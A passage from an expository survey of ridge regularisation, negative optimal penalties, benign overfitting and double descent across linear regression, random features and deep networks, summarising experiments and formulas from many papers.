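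Tsigler and Bartlett fit 60 noisy samples of cos(3x) with cosines of increasing frequency. With 2,000 equally weighted cosines, the fitted curve passes through every point but stays near zero between them, so the model learns almost nothing. Dividing each cosine by its frequency gives the low frequencies more weight. The model then recovers the smooth curve, and the high frequencies add narrow spikes that reach the noisy points.

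According to *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025), a similar structure seems to be necessary for benign overfitting in classification too. Isotropic features have this structure only when d is far larger than n, and the model then loses nearly all the signal, as with the unweighted cosines.

### Real data with a best penalty of zero or below

If the weak features already shrink the strong ones more than is ideal, a positive penalty increases the error. Kobak and colleagues noticed this in data from a liver toxicity study, which recorded the activity of 3,116 genes and ten clinical measurements for each of 64 rats. They used ridge regression to predict each measurement from the gene activity and chose the penalty by tenfold cross-validation. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the error had a clear minimum at a positive penalty, and models with much smaller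 penalties overfitted. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was the best for five of the ten measurements. For four others, the best penalty was larger, but the error with almost no penalty was close to the minimum. They report the same pattern in other gene-expression datasets.

The software used for these data tests only positive penalties, so negative optima were sought in a simulation with 64 examples. Every feature had variance 1.1, every pair of features had covariance 0.1, and all coefficients were equal, which puts the whole signal in the strongest principal component. The signal variance was ten times the noise variance. The best penalty was positive for small models, fell below zero at about 600 features and reached −150 at 1,000. The equation for κ also gives −150 at 1,000 features, and it shows that moving from no penalty to −150 lowers the test error by only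 about 1%.

They then took 64 handwritten digits from MNIST, turned each image into 2,000 random Fourier features, and predicted the digit's numerical value. Averaged over 80 of 100 random training sets, the best penalty was about −80. They left out the other 20 sets because a penalty in this range can make their error infinite.

A negative λ is risky because it makes the shrinkage factor γⱼ²/(γⱼ² + λ) greater than 1, so the penalty enlarges the coefficients, most of all in directions with small singular values. As λ approaches −γ²_min, where γ_min is the smallest non-zero singular value, the factor in that direction grows without limit. The usable range is therefore λ > −γ²_min, which differs between training sets. Among the 100 digit samples, the smallest γ²_min was 40.

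When d exceeds n, a negative penalty also leaves the ridge objective without a minimum. The part of the coefficient vector orthogonal to every training example can grow without limit, which lowers the objective without changing the fit. Tsigler and Bartlett therefore define the solution as Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, which always lies in the span of the training examples and is well defined throughout the usable range of λ.

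The next table uses the strong and weak features from before and increases the number of weak ones. All values are large-sample approximations.

| Features, d | Summed variance of weak features | Test error, no penalty | Best λ | Test error, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.313 | 5 | 0.308 |
| 500 | 4.8 | 0.370 | 7 | 0.321 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 0.338 | 4 | 0.329 |
| 2,000 | 19.8 | 0.342 | −2 | 0.340 |
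| 5,000 | 49.8 | 0.420 | −26 | 0.363 |
| 10,000 | 99.8 | 0.553 | −69 | 0.389 |

At 2,000 features, the weak features provide almost exactly the right amount of regularisation, so tuning the penalty barely reduces the error. At 5,000, they provide too much. A penalty of −26 cuts the bias from 0.143 to 0.053 but raises the variance from 0.027 to 0.060. It cannot bring the error back to 0.308, because undoing the shrinkage also lets more noise through. Penalties here are usable only down to about −38.

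### Why isotropic features always need a positive penalty

With isotropic features and any noise, the best penalty is above zero, however large the model. The expected error from each direction falls from the lower end of the usable range until λ reaches the tuned value, λ* = dσ²/‖β‖², and then rises, so zero and all negative penalties do worse than λ*. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) derives the same single minimum for large samples. When Kobak and colleagues removed the correlations from their simulation, the best penalty became positive everywhere, grew in proportion to the number of features and no longer depended on the number of examples.

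Unlike models with a few strong features, large isotropic models don't benefit from a negative penalty, even though they also have plenty of spare directions and, without a penalty, recover only n/d of each coefficient on average. The difference is in how much errors in the coefficients affect predictions. A negative penalty lengthens the part of the coefficient vector that the training examples span. If a few features are strong, this brings their coefficients closer to the truth. It also distorts the coefficients of the weak features, but these features vary so little that the distortion hardly affects predictions. If the features are isotropic, an error of a given size affects predictions equally in every direction. The part of the coefficient vector inside the span is already right on average, and no penalty can recover the part outside it, so lengthening adds both bias and variance.

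This explanation implies that a negative penalty can pay off only on new inputs. A result by Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, bears this out. They keep the training inputs, draw fresh noise and look for the penalty with the lowest error on those same inputs. It satisfies

λ = σ² Σⱼ wⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼbⱼ², with wⱼ = γⱼ⁴/(γⱼ² + λ)³

where bⱼ is the true coefficient along direction vⱼ. Every weight is positive in the usable range, so the right-hand side is positive whenever there is noise, whatever the features. The alignment of the signal still affects the size of the penalty: the larger the true coefficients in the heavily weighted directions, the smaller the best λ.

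Unequal feature strengths do not guarantee that the best penalty on new inputs is negative either. Dobriban and Wager found that when the coefficients are random with equal variance, the best penalty is dσ²/‖β‖² whatever the covariance, and this is never negative. Weak features are then as likely as strong ones to have large coefficients, so distorting the weak features does matter. An older theorem by Hoerl and Kennard guarantees that some positive penalty beats none for any fixed coefficients, but it requires XᵀX to be invertible, so it does not apply when d exceeds n.

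Even when the best penalty is guaranteed to be positive, using it may barely reduce test error. If a model has 10,000 isotropic features, 100 examples, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the best penalty is 2,500. Using it lowers a test error of about 1.24 by only 0.0005, because the penalty changes the fit only in the directions the examples span, which are just 1% of the total. In the running example, tuning the penalty gained little even at d = 400.

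Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, found a case outside the guarantee. When they added pure-noise features with the same variance as the real ones, which keeps the features isotropic, the best penalty stayed positive. They then added pure-noise examples instead, with random feature values and a response of zero. These extra rows enlarge XᵀX but leave Xᵀy unchanged, so ordinary least squares shrinks the coefficients as if it had a penalty. The best additional penalty can then be negative, even with a small number of independent features.

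### What decides the sign

Tsigler and Bartlett give general conditions under which the best penalty is negative. Let k be the point where the strong features end, with at least one strong feature and far fewer than n, and let A = Σ_{i≤k} βᵢ²/sᵢ. For a large enough constant C, it is sufficient that

- the noise is small: σ² ≤ (A/C) × the smaller of T²/(nk) and T⁴/(n³Σ_{i>k} sᵢ²)
- the variances drop sharply after the k-th feature, so that the weak features have a high effective rank: T/(n s_{k+1}) > C
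- the weak features carry little signal: Σ_{i>k} sᵢβᵢ² ≤ (A/C)(T/n)²

The theorem assumes independent features and coefficients with random signs. Tsigler and Bartlett do not know whether the conditions are also necessary, and they leave the constant unspecified. The example with 5,000 features shows roughly how much each property matters. Each row below changes one thing and keeps the total signal at 1.

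| Change to the example | Best λ |
|---|---|
| None | −26 |
| Noise variance 1 instead of 0.25 | −10 |
| Noise variance 2 | 8 |
| Half the signal in the weak features | −8 |
| 71% of the signal in the weak features | 17 |
| 498 weak features of variance 0.1 | 0 |
| 249 weak features of variance 0.2 | 11 |

The best penalty changes sign when the noise variance reaches about 1.5, or when the weak features carry about 60% of the signal. The weak features account for 71% of the total variance, so in the row where they carry 71% of the signal, all coefficients have the same typical size. The value in that row agrees with σ²/τ², the random-coefficient form of dσ²/‖β‖², where τ² is the mean squared coefficient. In the last two rows, the summed variance of the weak features is still 49.8, but fewer features share it. They absorb the noise less evenly, so the model needs more explicit regularisation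 even though the implicit penalty is nominally the same.

*On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) works out the large-sample theory of negative penalties and derives the best penalty when each direction can have its own weight.

Kim and Oh (2025), in *A Ridge Too Far*, start from a baseline with a positive penalty that already shrinks too much. They find that a negative adjustment to this penalty helps when the signal lies in the weak directions of a small, fixed set of features. Ordinary ridge shrinks those directions most, so reducing the penalty recovers the signal. This result appears to contradict the condition on alignment, but only because the adjustment is measured from an excessive penalty, and the total penalty can remain above zero. In both settings, going lower helps because there is already too much shrinkage, either from many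 weak features or from an earlier choice of λ.

### When near-zero training error is best

Benign overfitting means that an exact fit does little harm. In *More is Better in Modern Machine Learning*, Simon, Karkada and colleagues (2023) ask when the best predictions require a nearly exact fit. They first extend the guarantee for larger models: in regression on random features, test error with a tuned penalty never rises as the number of features grows, whatever the feature variances and the target. They prove this for a formula for test error that they derive without full rigour, though it closely matches their experiments on real images. Since adding features never makes predictions worse when the penalty is tuned, they then study the limit of infinitely many features, which is kernel ridge regression.

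They measure overfitting by the ratio of training error to test error, which equals (λ/nκ)². It is 0 for an exact fit and approaches 1 under very heavy regularisation. They assume that the feature variances fall as i⁻ᵃ, and the signal in each feature, sᵢβᵢ², as i⁻ᵇ. For large n, the best ratio is zero exactly when

relative noise ≤ (b − a)/(a(a − 1))

Relative noise is the noise variance divided by the test error that an unpenalised fit would have if the data had no noise. With a = 1.5 and b = 2, the limit on relative noise is two thirds. A larger b raises this limit because it concentrates the signal in the strong features. If b is smaller than a, some regularisation is best even without noise, but often only a little. For example, with a = 2 and b = 1.8, the training error at the best penalty is about 1% of the test error.

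Simon and colleagues prove that regularising more than this raises the test error to at least 1 + [(a − 1)/a]²(√R − √R*)² times its minimum, where R is the ratio of training error to test error and R* is the best value of that ratio. For a = 2 and R* = 0, a training error one quarter of the test error means that the test error is at least 6% above its minimum.

Overfitting in these problems is not benign in the sense of Bartlett and colleagues. An exact fit turns a noise variance of σ² into a test error of at least aσ², so the excess vanishes only as a approaches 1. Fitting closely is still best if the signal the model would otherwise miss outweighs the noise it picks up. The condition therefore concerns relative noise. If the noise variance is fixed, the missed signal shrinks as n grows until the noise dominates and regularisation becomes worthwhile again. Simon and colleagues consider only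 penalties of zero or more, but they note that a negative penalty would generally do better still when their inequality holds strictly.

Simon and colleagues tested the prediction on three sets of images: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). They used kernel ridge regression with the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They estimated a and b from how two quantities changed with sample size, one computed from the kernel matrix and the other the test error of an unpenalised fit. On all three sets the lowest test error came at a training error close to zero, and they found no sign of appreciable noise in the data. When they added noise to the labels, the best ratio rose above zero, and the theoretical curves followed the measured errors closely.

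## Tests on random features and neural networks

Neural networks learn features during training, so the linear results don't apply directly. Random-feature regression, which fits a linear model to fixed random non-linear functions of the inputs, is an intermediate case. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) describes it as a two-layer network that trains only its second layer and leaves the first at its random starting values. The number of hidden units is the number of features, d, and a ridge penalty amounts to weight decay on the second layer.

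### Random features

Mei and Montanari derived a formula for the test error of this model when d, n and the number of input dimensions, D, are all large and in fixed proportion. Test error peaks at d = n, and the peak shrinks as λ grows. In curves computed from the formula, for ten training examples per input dimension and signal-to-noise ratios of 5 and 1/5, test error falls steadily as the model grows if λ is tuned at each size. The later theorem of Simon and colleagues covers far more general targets, and also shows that extra training examples never increase test error when λ is tuned.

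In this model, both bias and variance grow without limit at the threshold, even if the response is a noise-free linear function of the inputs. Both fall as d increases past the threshold. This differs from the isotropic case partly because bias is defined differently. Mei and Montanari average over the noise alone, so their bias includes errors that depend on the particular training inputs and random weights. In the isotropic family, the omitted signal causes the same kind of error, but the formulas include it in the variance, through s².

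Mei and Montanari also found that very wide models sometimes do best with a vanishingly small penalty. This happens because the non-linear function supplies the implicit penalty described earlier. For a standard Gaussian input, the ReLU function, max(0, z), is the sum of a constant, a linear part with slope ½, and a remainder with variance 0.091. In a very wide model, the linear parts add up to ordinary regression on the D raw inputs. The remainders are almost unrelated from one input to the next, so they act like a large number of weak features. Together they have the same effect as a ridge penalty of D × 0.091/0.25, or about 0.36D, on the raw inputs.

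The tuned penalty for D isotropic inputs is D divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. The implicit penalty alone is therefore enough once that ratio reaches 0.25/0.091, about 2.75. Mei and Montanari's formula for the critical ratio simplifies to exactly this value, however many examples there are per input dimension. A positive λ lowers the error when the signal-to-noise ratio is below this value, but any positive λ raises the error when the ratio is above it. (Their printed proposition swaps the two cases, but their text and plots match the order given here.) The signal-to-noise ratio here counts the non-linear part of the response as noise, because the model cannot learn it with so few examples.

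Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that when the number of features d and the sample size n are far apart and the penalty is small, the test error is close to whichever is larger, the error with the same data and unlimited features or the error with the same features and unlimited data. Once d is well above n, the amount of data limits performance, so adding more features barely reduces the test error.

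Nakkiran and colleagues tested random features on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images in ten classes. They turned each image into a list of 784 numbers, multiplied it by Gaussian random weights and applied ReLU. They fitted ridge regression with one output per class to 500 training images. With no penalty or too small a penalty, the share of misclassified test images rose to a peak and then fell as the number of features grew. The peak disappeared when they used the best penalty for each number of features.

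They also fixed the number of features at 500 and varied the number of images. The error again peaked under weak penalties and fell steadily under the best penalty. The best λ appeared to be the same for every number of images, as the isotropic theory predicts, even though these features are far from isotropic.

### Deep networks and label noise

Even when all its layers are trained, a network can behave like a linear model if its weights hardly move from their starting values. Its output is then nearly linear in the changes to the weights, and training amounts to regression on a fixed set of features. Networks that learn useful features leave this regime, and the evidence about them comes from experiments.

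In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues reported peaks in test error for image classifiers and translation networks. In their main example, they varied the width of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and trained it on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15% label noise (15% of the training labels were deliberately made wrong). Test error peaked at the width where the network could just fit the training set. Changing the optimiser, the amount of data or the amount of label noise moved this threshold, and the peak moved with it.

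Without added label noise, the peak was much smaller and "easy to miss", though it still appeared in some settings. In translation, for example, a network of intermediate size did worse after training on 4.5 times as many sentences, because the extra data had moved the threshold up to that network's size.

Training was also long, lasting up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) in the ResNet-18 runs with 15% label noise that *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes. Over such a run, the test error of one large network can fall, rise and fall again. In the *Deep Double Descent* plots of test error against both network size and training time, the region of high error follows the line where networks first fit the training set. Smaller networks take longer to fit it, or never do, so the peak may not appear in a short run.

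In a 2020 paper, Nakkiran and colleagues added weight decay to one of these set-ups. They chose five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, because this combination shows a peak without added label noise. The four convolutional layers had k, 2k, 4k and 8k channels, and they varied k to change the model's size. Each network trained for a million steps of stochastic gradient descent on randomly flipped and cropped images. Strong weight decay made training unstable, so they kept the version with the lowest training loss from the last 5,000 steps.

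Networks with little or no weight decay showed double descent. With the best weight decay at each width, test error was "largely monotonic". No single weight decay was best at every width, just as the tuned penalty in the running example changes with d. The result supports the linear account, but it is weaker than the theorems on isotropic regression, which rule out any rise in test error. It also comes from one family of networks and one dataset.

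Some networks have no clear peak to remove. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports a peak near the threshold for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. But for fully connected networks on 10,000 MNIST digits, test accuracy rises from 89.7% at width 8 to 95.4% at width 32, where the network first fits every training image, and to 96.1% at width 64.

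*Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) covers networks with one hidden layer, widths from 2 to 10,000 and training sets of 100 to 60,000 digits. The curves show only the part of double descent beyond the threshold, without the peak. The networks had no explicit regularisation, so an explicit penalty cannot be the reason the peak is missing.

*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) also finds that the peak does not always appear, and that label noise makes it higher and moves it to larger models. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), studies of how language models improve with size generally show no double descent.

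### Early stopping as a relative of ridge

Many practitioners regularise a network by ending its training early. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) notes that this makes double descent in deep networks less pronounced. Linear regression shows why. Start gradient descent on ½‖y − Xβ‖² from zero, with step size η. After t steps, the coefficient along direction vⱼ has reached a share

1 − (1 − ηγⱼ²)ᵗ ≈ 1 − exp(−ηtγⱼ²)

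of its final, ridgeless value. In ridge regression the corresponding share is γⱼ²/(γⱼ² + λ). For small singular values, the two shares are nearly equal if

λ = 1/(ηt)

so training for twice as long is roughly like halving the penalty. Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, use the same approximation and treat a finite training time as an addition of 1/(ηt) to any penalty already present.

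| Squared singular value, as a multiple of λ = 1/(ηt) | Share under ridge | Share under early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.91 | above 0.999 |

Early stopping also caps the noise that any direction can add, at about 0.41ηt times the noise variance, compared with 0.25/λ times for ridge. The directions that amplify noise most are the slowest to fit, so early stopping can suppress the peak at d = n by the same mechanism as ridge.

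The match breaks down in strong directions, which early stopping fits almost completely while ridge still shrinks them. To reproduce early stopping exactly, ridge would need a different penalty in each direction:

λⱼ = γⱼ²(1 − ηγⱼ²)ᵗ / [1 − (1 − ηγⱼ²)ᵗ]

This is close to 1/(ηt) in weak directions and falls towards zero in strong ones. At γⱼ² = 3/(ηt), it is 0.16/(ηt). The same mismatch appears in reverse in *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), where an explicit match to ridge needs a separate stopping time for each coordinate, which the paper acknowledges nobody would use to train a model.

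Early stopping can also end training too soon. Pezeshki and colleagues analyse a linear model with two groups of features, one much stronger than the other. Test error falls as the model learns the strong group, rises as it begins to overfit that group, and falls again when it learns the weak group. Stopping at the first minimum therefore misses the benefit of the weak features.

Pezeshki and colleagues then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise, for 1,000 epochs at many levels of weight decay. Under strong weight decay, test error fell and did not rise again. Under moderate weight decay it fell and then rose, and under weak weight decay it fell, rose and fell again during training. Their linear model gives the same three patterns. They suggest that moderate weight decay prevents the network from learning the slower features at all.

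### Two descents as the penalty varies

As mentioned earlier, test error can dip twice as λ changes at a fixed model size. Yilmaz and Heckel derive this in *Regularization-wise double descent*. When there are far fewer features than examples, feature i, with variance sᵢ and coefficient βᵢ, adds approximately

[sᵢβᵢ²(λ/n)² + sᵢ²σ²/n] / (sᵢ + λ/n)²

to the test error. This contribution falls and then rises as λ increases, with its minimum at λ = σ²/βᵢ². Features with different coefficients therefore need different penalties.

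In Yilmaz and Heckel's example, one feature has coefficient 1.5 and standard deviation 1, and the other has coefficient 10 and standard deviation 0.15. Each contributes a signal of 2.25, but the second needs a penalty about 44 times smaller. The table uses their formula with 100 examples and a noise variance of 225, and excludes the noise in new responses.

| Penalty λ | Error from first feature | Error from second feature | Total |
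|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 2.75 | 2.13 | 1.14 | 3.27 |
| 15 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| 82 | 1.14 | 2.13 | 3.27 |
| Very large | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 100 for the first, 2.25 for the second | 1.125 | 1.125 | 2.25 |

As the penalty decreases from a very large value, the error falls to 3.27, rises to 3.48, falls to 3.27 again and then rises to 4.50. At the first minimum, the model estimates the first feature's coefficient well but keeps the second's close to zero. At the second minimum, it estimates the second feature's coefficient well, but its estimate of the first is too noisy.

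Yilmaz and Heckel give each feature its own penalty, σ²/βᵢ². This makes the two minima coincide, removes the double descent and lowers the error to 2.25, which no single penalty can achieve. An analyst doesn't normally know the coefficients βᵢ, so in practice the separate penalties need tuning too.

In this example, the total has two minima only when the noise variance is between about 1.6 and 3.2 times the number of examples, far more than the signal. Less noise is enough to produce two minima if many weaker features share the signal at each scale, because the outcome depends on how σ²/n compares with the signal in one feature. With one strong coefficient at each scale and ordinary noise, the total has a single minimum.

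Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, apply a penalty of this form to real data, though for a different reason. They reconstruct maps of sea surface temperature, each with 44,219 grid points, from sensor readings at up to 200 locations. Their linear model describes each map as a combination of 100 patterns learned from past weeks. The penalty on each pattern's coefficient is the assumed noise variance divided by that coefficient's usual variance. Without a penalty, the error often spikes when the number of sensors is close to 100. The penalty removes this spike in every combination of sensor placement, noise and data that they tried.

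Yilmaz and Heckel looked for the same two descents in networks. They first trained a two-layer ReLU network on noisy data from a linear model whose feature variances fell geometrically. Test error had two minima as weight decay varied. Penalising the second layer more than the first removed the extra minimum and gave a lower best error than one shared penalty. The linear theory suggested this remedy but did not prove that it would work, because the weights had moved too far from their starting values for a linear approximation of the network to hold.

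In two deeper networks, a five-layer convolutional network and ResNet-18, error had two minima as weight decay varied. Both networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. One minimum was near the usual weight decay, and the other, at a much larger value, gave similar accuracy. The convolutional network also showed a milder version of the effect on CIFAR-100 without label noise.

These experiments also confirm that early stopping and weight decay affect test error differently. In the two-layer network, test error had two descents as weight decay varied but not as training time varied. In the five-layer network on noisy CIFAR-10, it had two descents in both cases, but the two minima were about equally low only when weight decay varied. Combining the methods worked better than using either alone. Early stopping removed the second descent over weight decay, and tuned weight decay removed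 the one over training time.

Yilmaz and Heckel also tested dropout, which randomly switches off a share of a network's units at each training step. In the five-layer network with 20% label noise, test error followed a single U-shaped curve as that share changed, and was lowest at 0.4. Explicit regularisation therefore does not always produce two descents.

### Networks in which weight decay left the peak

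Quétu and Tartaglione (2023), in *Can we avoid Double Descent in Deep Neural Networks?*, found that weight decay removed the peak from a small network but not from a larger one. They varied the number of weights in each network by pruning. After training a network, they removed the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the others to their initial values and trained again, repeating this until 99.9% of the weights were gone. They made 10%, 20% or 50% of the training labels wrong.

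A weight decay of 0.0001 turned the dip in test accuracy near the threshold into a plateau for LeNet-300, a small fully connected network, on MNIST with 10% label noise. ResNet-18 showed double descent on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at every noise level tested, with or without that weight decay.

This result is partly unsurprising, because Quétu and Tartaglione used the same weight decay at all sizes, and a weak fixed penalty also leaves a peak in linear regression. But they also tried a range of weight decays for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 10% label noise. Even a weight decay strong enough to stop the network from learning its training set did not entirely remove the double descent. In the isotropic linear model, a penalty that strong always removes the peak.

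It may matter that the successful CIFAR-100 test had no added label noise and compared networks of different widths instead of pruned networks. Pruned networks differ from narrow ones because training a larger network, wrong labels included, determines which weights survive. Quétu and Tartaglione also do not report the curve from choosing the best weight decay separately at each size, which is the comparison the linear theorems address.

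Other forms of regularisation did no better on a harder version of the task. *DSD²* (2023) compares dropout, data augmentation, weight decay and a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with half the labels wrong. None of the four removed the peak. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 only moved the peak towards larger, less pruned networks. Raising the absolute-value penalty from 0.00001 to 0.0001 made training fail.

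*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports a similar shift without pruning. It trains networks on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed value, with some wrong answers in the training data. Double descent appears with several activation functions, noise levels and optimisers. Stronger weight decay delays the second descent and moves the interpolation threshold to larger networks, so a network needs more parameters before it can fit the wrong answers. In isotropic ridge regression, the peak in the noise multiplier shifts the same way but also shrinks.

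Tuned weight decay has worked better in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (2023) reports that it relieves the peak caused by pruning, and that stronger weight decay also avoids the peak but lowers accuracy, a trade-off also found in ridge regression. With half the labels wrong, however, tuned weight decay only shrank the peak.

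## Does regularisation explain why large models avoid harmful overfitting?

Large models avoid harmful overfitting in two senses. Practitioners rarely see test error peak as they enlarge a model, and the largest models usually have low test error. Regularisation need not explain both. In the running example with equally useful features, a tuned ridge penalty removes the peak but barely improves the largest model, which predicts best mainly because it includes every useful feature.

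Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to neural networks. Some think large models avoid harmful overfitting because of regularisation and tuning, while others credit inductive biases in the models and their training. Others argue that most language models are too small, relative to their training data, to overfit it.

### Regularisation and tuning

Kasy argues in a lecture that there is no double descent with proper regularisation and tuning, whether the analyst chooses a ridge penalty by cross-validation or stops gradient descent according to error on held-out data. The peak appears only in models "trained to completion", and it appears in linear regression as well as in networks. In his view, double descent does not mean that classical learning theory is wrong, that deep learning is fundamentally different, or that it is worthwhile to keep adding computing power without new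 data.

A scaling law, an empirical formula for how test error depends on the number of examples n and the model size d, shows why new data still matters. Kasy gives a common form:

L(n, d) = A/nᵃ + B/dᵇ + L₀

The other symbols are fitted constants. A larger model reduces only the term B/dᵇ. If n is fixed, A/nᵃ does not change, and increasing the model's size further brings the error closer to a floor.

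Jeffares and van der Schaar take a similar position in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. Practitioners normally regularise their networks with penalties and through early stopping and stochastic gradient descent, and theory does not predict a peak under these conditions. They suggest this may be why studies of scaling in language models and vision transformers do not show one. They treat double descent as an edge case that matters little in applications, and would rather researchers used it to test broad theories than explained it for its own sake.

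Some evidence from scaling studies supports this explanation. In *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022) note that Kaplan and colleagues needed regularisation, such as early stopping, to obtain the smooth formula in their 2020 paper, the best-known early scaling study of language models.

The linear theory only partly supports the stronger claim that larger models always do better if training stops when held-out error stops improving. Early stopping does limit the noise that enters through small singular values. But when the most useful features come first, test error under isotropic ridge regression rises with model size even with a tuned penalty, and early stopping offers no better guarantee.

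Some regularised networks still show a peak, as Quétu and Tartaglione's pruned networks did. This counts against the claim that proper regularisation removes the peak. A defender can fairly reply that tuning weight decay separately at each size might have removed it, as it largely did in the CIFAR-100 experiment. But if every peak counts as proof that the regularisation was not proper, no experiment could refute the claim. Testing it requires a rule for choosing the penalty that does not depend on the shape of the curve, such as the cross-validation Kasy recommends.

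The absence of a double descent peak in scaling studies is also weak evidence that regularisation prevents harmful overfitting. Regularisation may have removed the peak, but a model far too small to fit its training data would show no peak either. And if stochastic gradient descent counts as regularisation, this explanation overlaps with the view that large models avoid harmful overfitting mainly because of the training procedure's implicit bias.

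A penalty can also create a peak in test error. *The Mathematical Theory of Double Descent as Shrinkage not Overfitting* (Yu, 2025) studies multilayer networks with a penalty on their path norm, which multiplies the weights along each route from input to output and combines the results. Yu proves that under a particular schedule of penalties, test error falls, rises and falls again as the network gets wider. The schedule strengthens the penalty as the network approaches the threshold, and the error rises because of the extra shrinkage, not because the network fits noise. Yu chose the schedule to suit the proof, so the result is not evidence against tuning the penalty. Yu also does not claim that the result explains the peak in unregularised networks.

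### Preferences built into models and training

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that convolutional networks could fit photographs with random labels. Such networks still predict well on new photographs when they train on the true labels, so limited capacity cannot explain how they avoid overfitting. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these enormous models are simple.

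Wilson replies in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that suitable measures have existed for decades. His central idea is the soft inductive bias, which means that a model should be able to represent almost anything but be biased towards simple solutions among those that fit. He illustrates it with a degree-15 polynomial that has a penalty on each squared coefficient. The penalty grows geometrically with the power of x, so the fit uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. On three problems and at every sample size tested, this polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial. A degree-150 version fits structured data sensibly and can also fit pure noise exactly, much as the networks fitted random labels.

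The measure of simplicity is the size of the trained model after compression. Suppose the coding scheme is fixed in advance and the model compresses to C bits. For classification with n independent examples, the following bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

test error ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The bound on a network's error does not directly depend on its number of parameters. If a network fits all 50,000 training labels and compresses to 10,000 bits, then with 95% confidence it misclassifies at most 26% of new images. If it compresses to 1,000 bits, the limit is 8%. Wilson cites a published error bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

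The bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones. Recording 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them usually cannot be compressed to much less. At that size the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

According to Wilson, larger networks often compress to fewer bits after training than smaller ones do. He calls the reason an open question but offers a partial explanation. Adding parameters may greatly increase the volume of flat solutions, whose weights can be stored with less precision because small changes to them don't raise the loss much. If flat solutions vastly outnumber the ones that overfit, the choice of training algorithm should matter little. In the experiments he cites, gradient descent on the full dataset nearly matched stochastic gradient descent on large residual networks, and even drawing weights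 at random until a set fit the data gave competitive results.

This is a good account of why a huge model can predict well, but it does not show that explicit regularisation is secondary. Wilson's polynomial relies on an explicit penalty. His bound applies to a compressible model regardless of what made it compressible, and weight decay could be part of the cause.

A built-in preference does not remove the peak, either. Ridgeless regression prefers short coefficient vectors, but at d = n only one vector fits the training data exactly, so the preference has no effect. An explicit penalty still works there because it allows a slightly worse fit to the training data in exchange for a much shorter vector. In models with many weak features, however, the implicit penalty can be strong enough that no explicit one is needed.

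Some AI safety researchers infer from double descent that larger models are simpler. Among models with zero training error, the larger ones often predict better. Since they all fit the training data equally well, the researchers argue, the improvement must come from which solutions training tends to find, and if it tends to find simple ones, larger models must have found simpler solutions. This matters to them because they worry that training might favour networks that run their own internal search for ways to meet an objective, which could be a compact way to do well on many tasks. Sceptics reply that double descent occurs in some settings but may not be typical, and that the argument covers only models past the interpolation threshold, which powerful systems with vast training sets may never reach. "Simple" is also ambiguous. The norm of a ridgeless linear model's coefficient vector does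 tend to shrink past the threshold, but a vector with a small norm can still take a long description to specify.

### Parameter count as a measure of complexity

In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar re-ran the experiments of Belkin and colleagues on decision trees, boosting and linear regression. They objected to the horizontal axis of the double descent curve because each curve combined two different ways of adding parameters along it.

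Decision trees show this most clearly. The original experiment added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added more trees and averaged their predictions. For a fixed number of trees, adding leaves lowers test error at first and sometimes raises it later, whereas adding trees with a fixed number of leaves only lowers it. The second descent begins where the experiment switches from leaves to trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching earlier.

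Linear regression makes a similar switch automatically at d = n. When d > n, the minimum-norm solution gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on n new features, which are the directions vⱼ that the training examples span. Each added feature brings another coefficient to fit only until d reaches n. After that, the number of fitted coefficients stays at n, and more features only improve the directions.

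Curth and colleagues separated the two effects using 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They fitted only the leading directions, varying both the number of directions and the number of surplus features used to construct them. Error fell and then rose as they kept more directions, but it fell as they added surplus features. They could produce several peaks in the error by alternating between adding directions and adding surplus features. Keeping fewer than n directions is itself regularisation, because it discards the smallest singular values.

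They then replaced the number of parameters with an effective number. For a linear method, the prediction at a new input x is a weighted sum of the training responses, with weights wᵢ(x). Their measure is

effective parameters = n × average over test inputs of Σᵢ wᵢ(x)²

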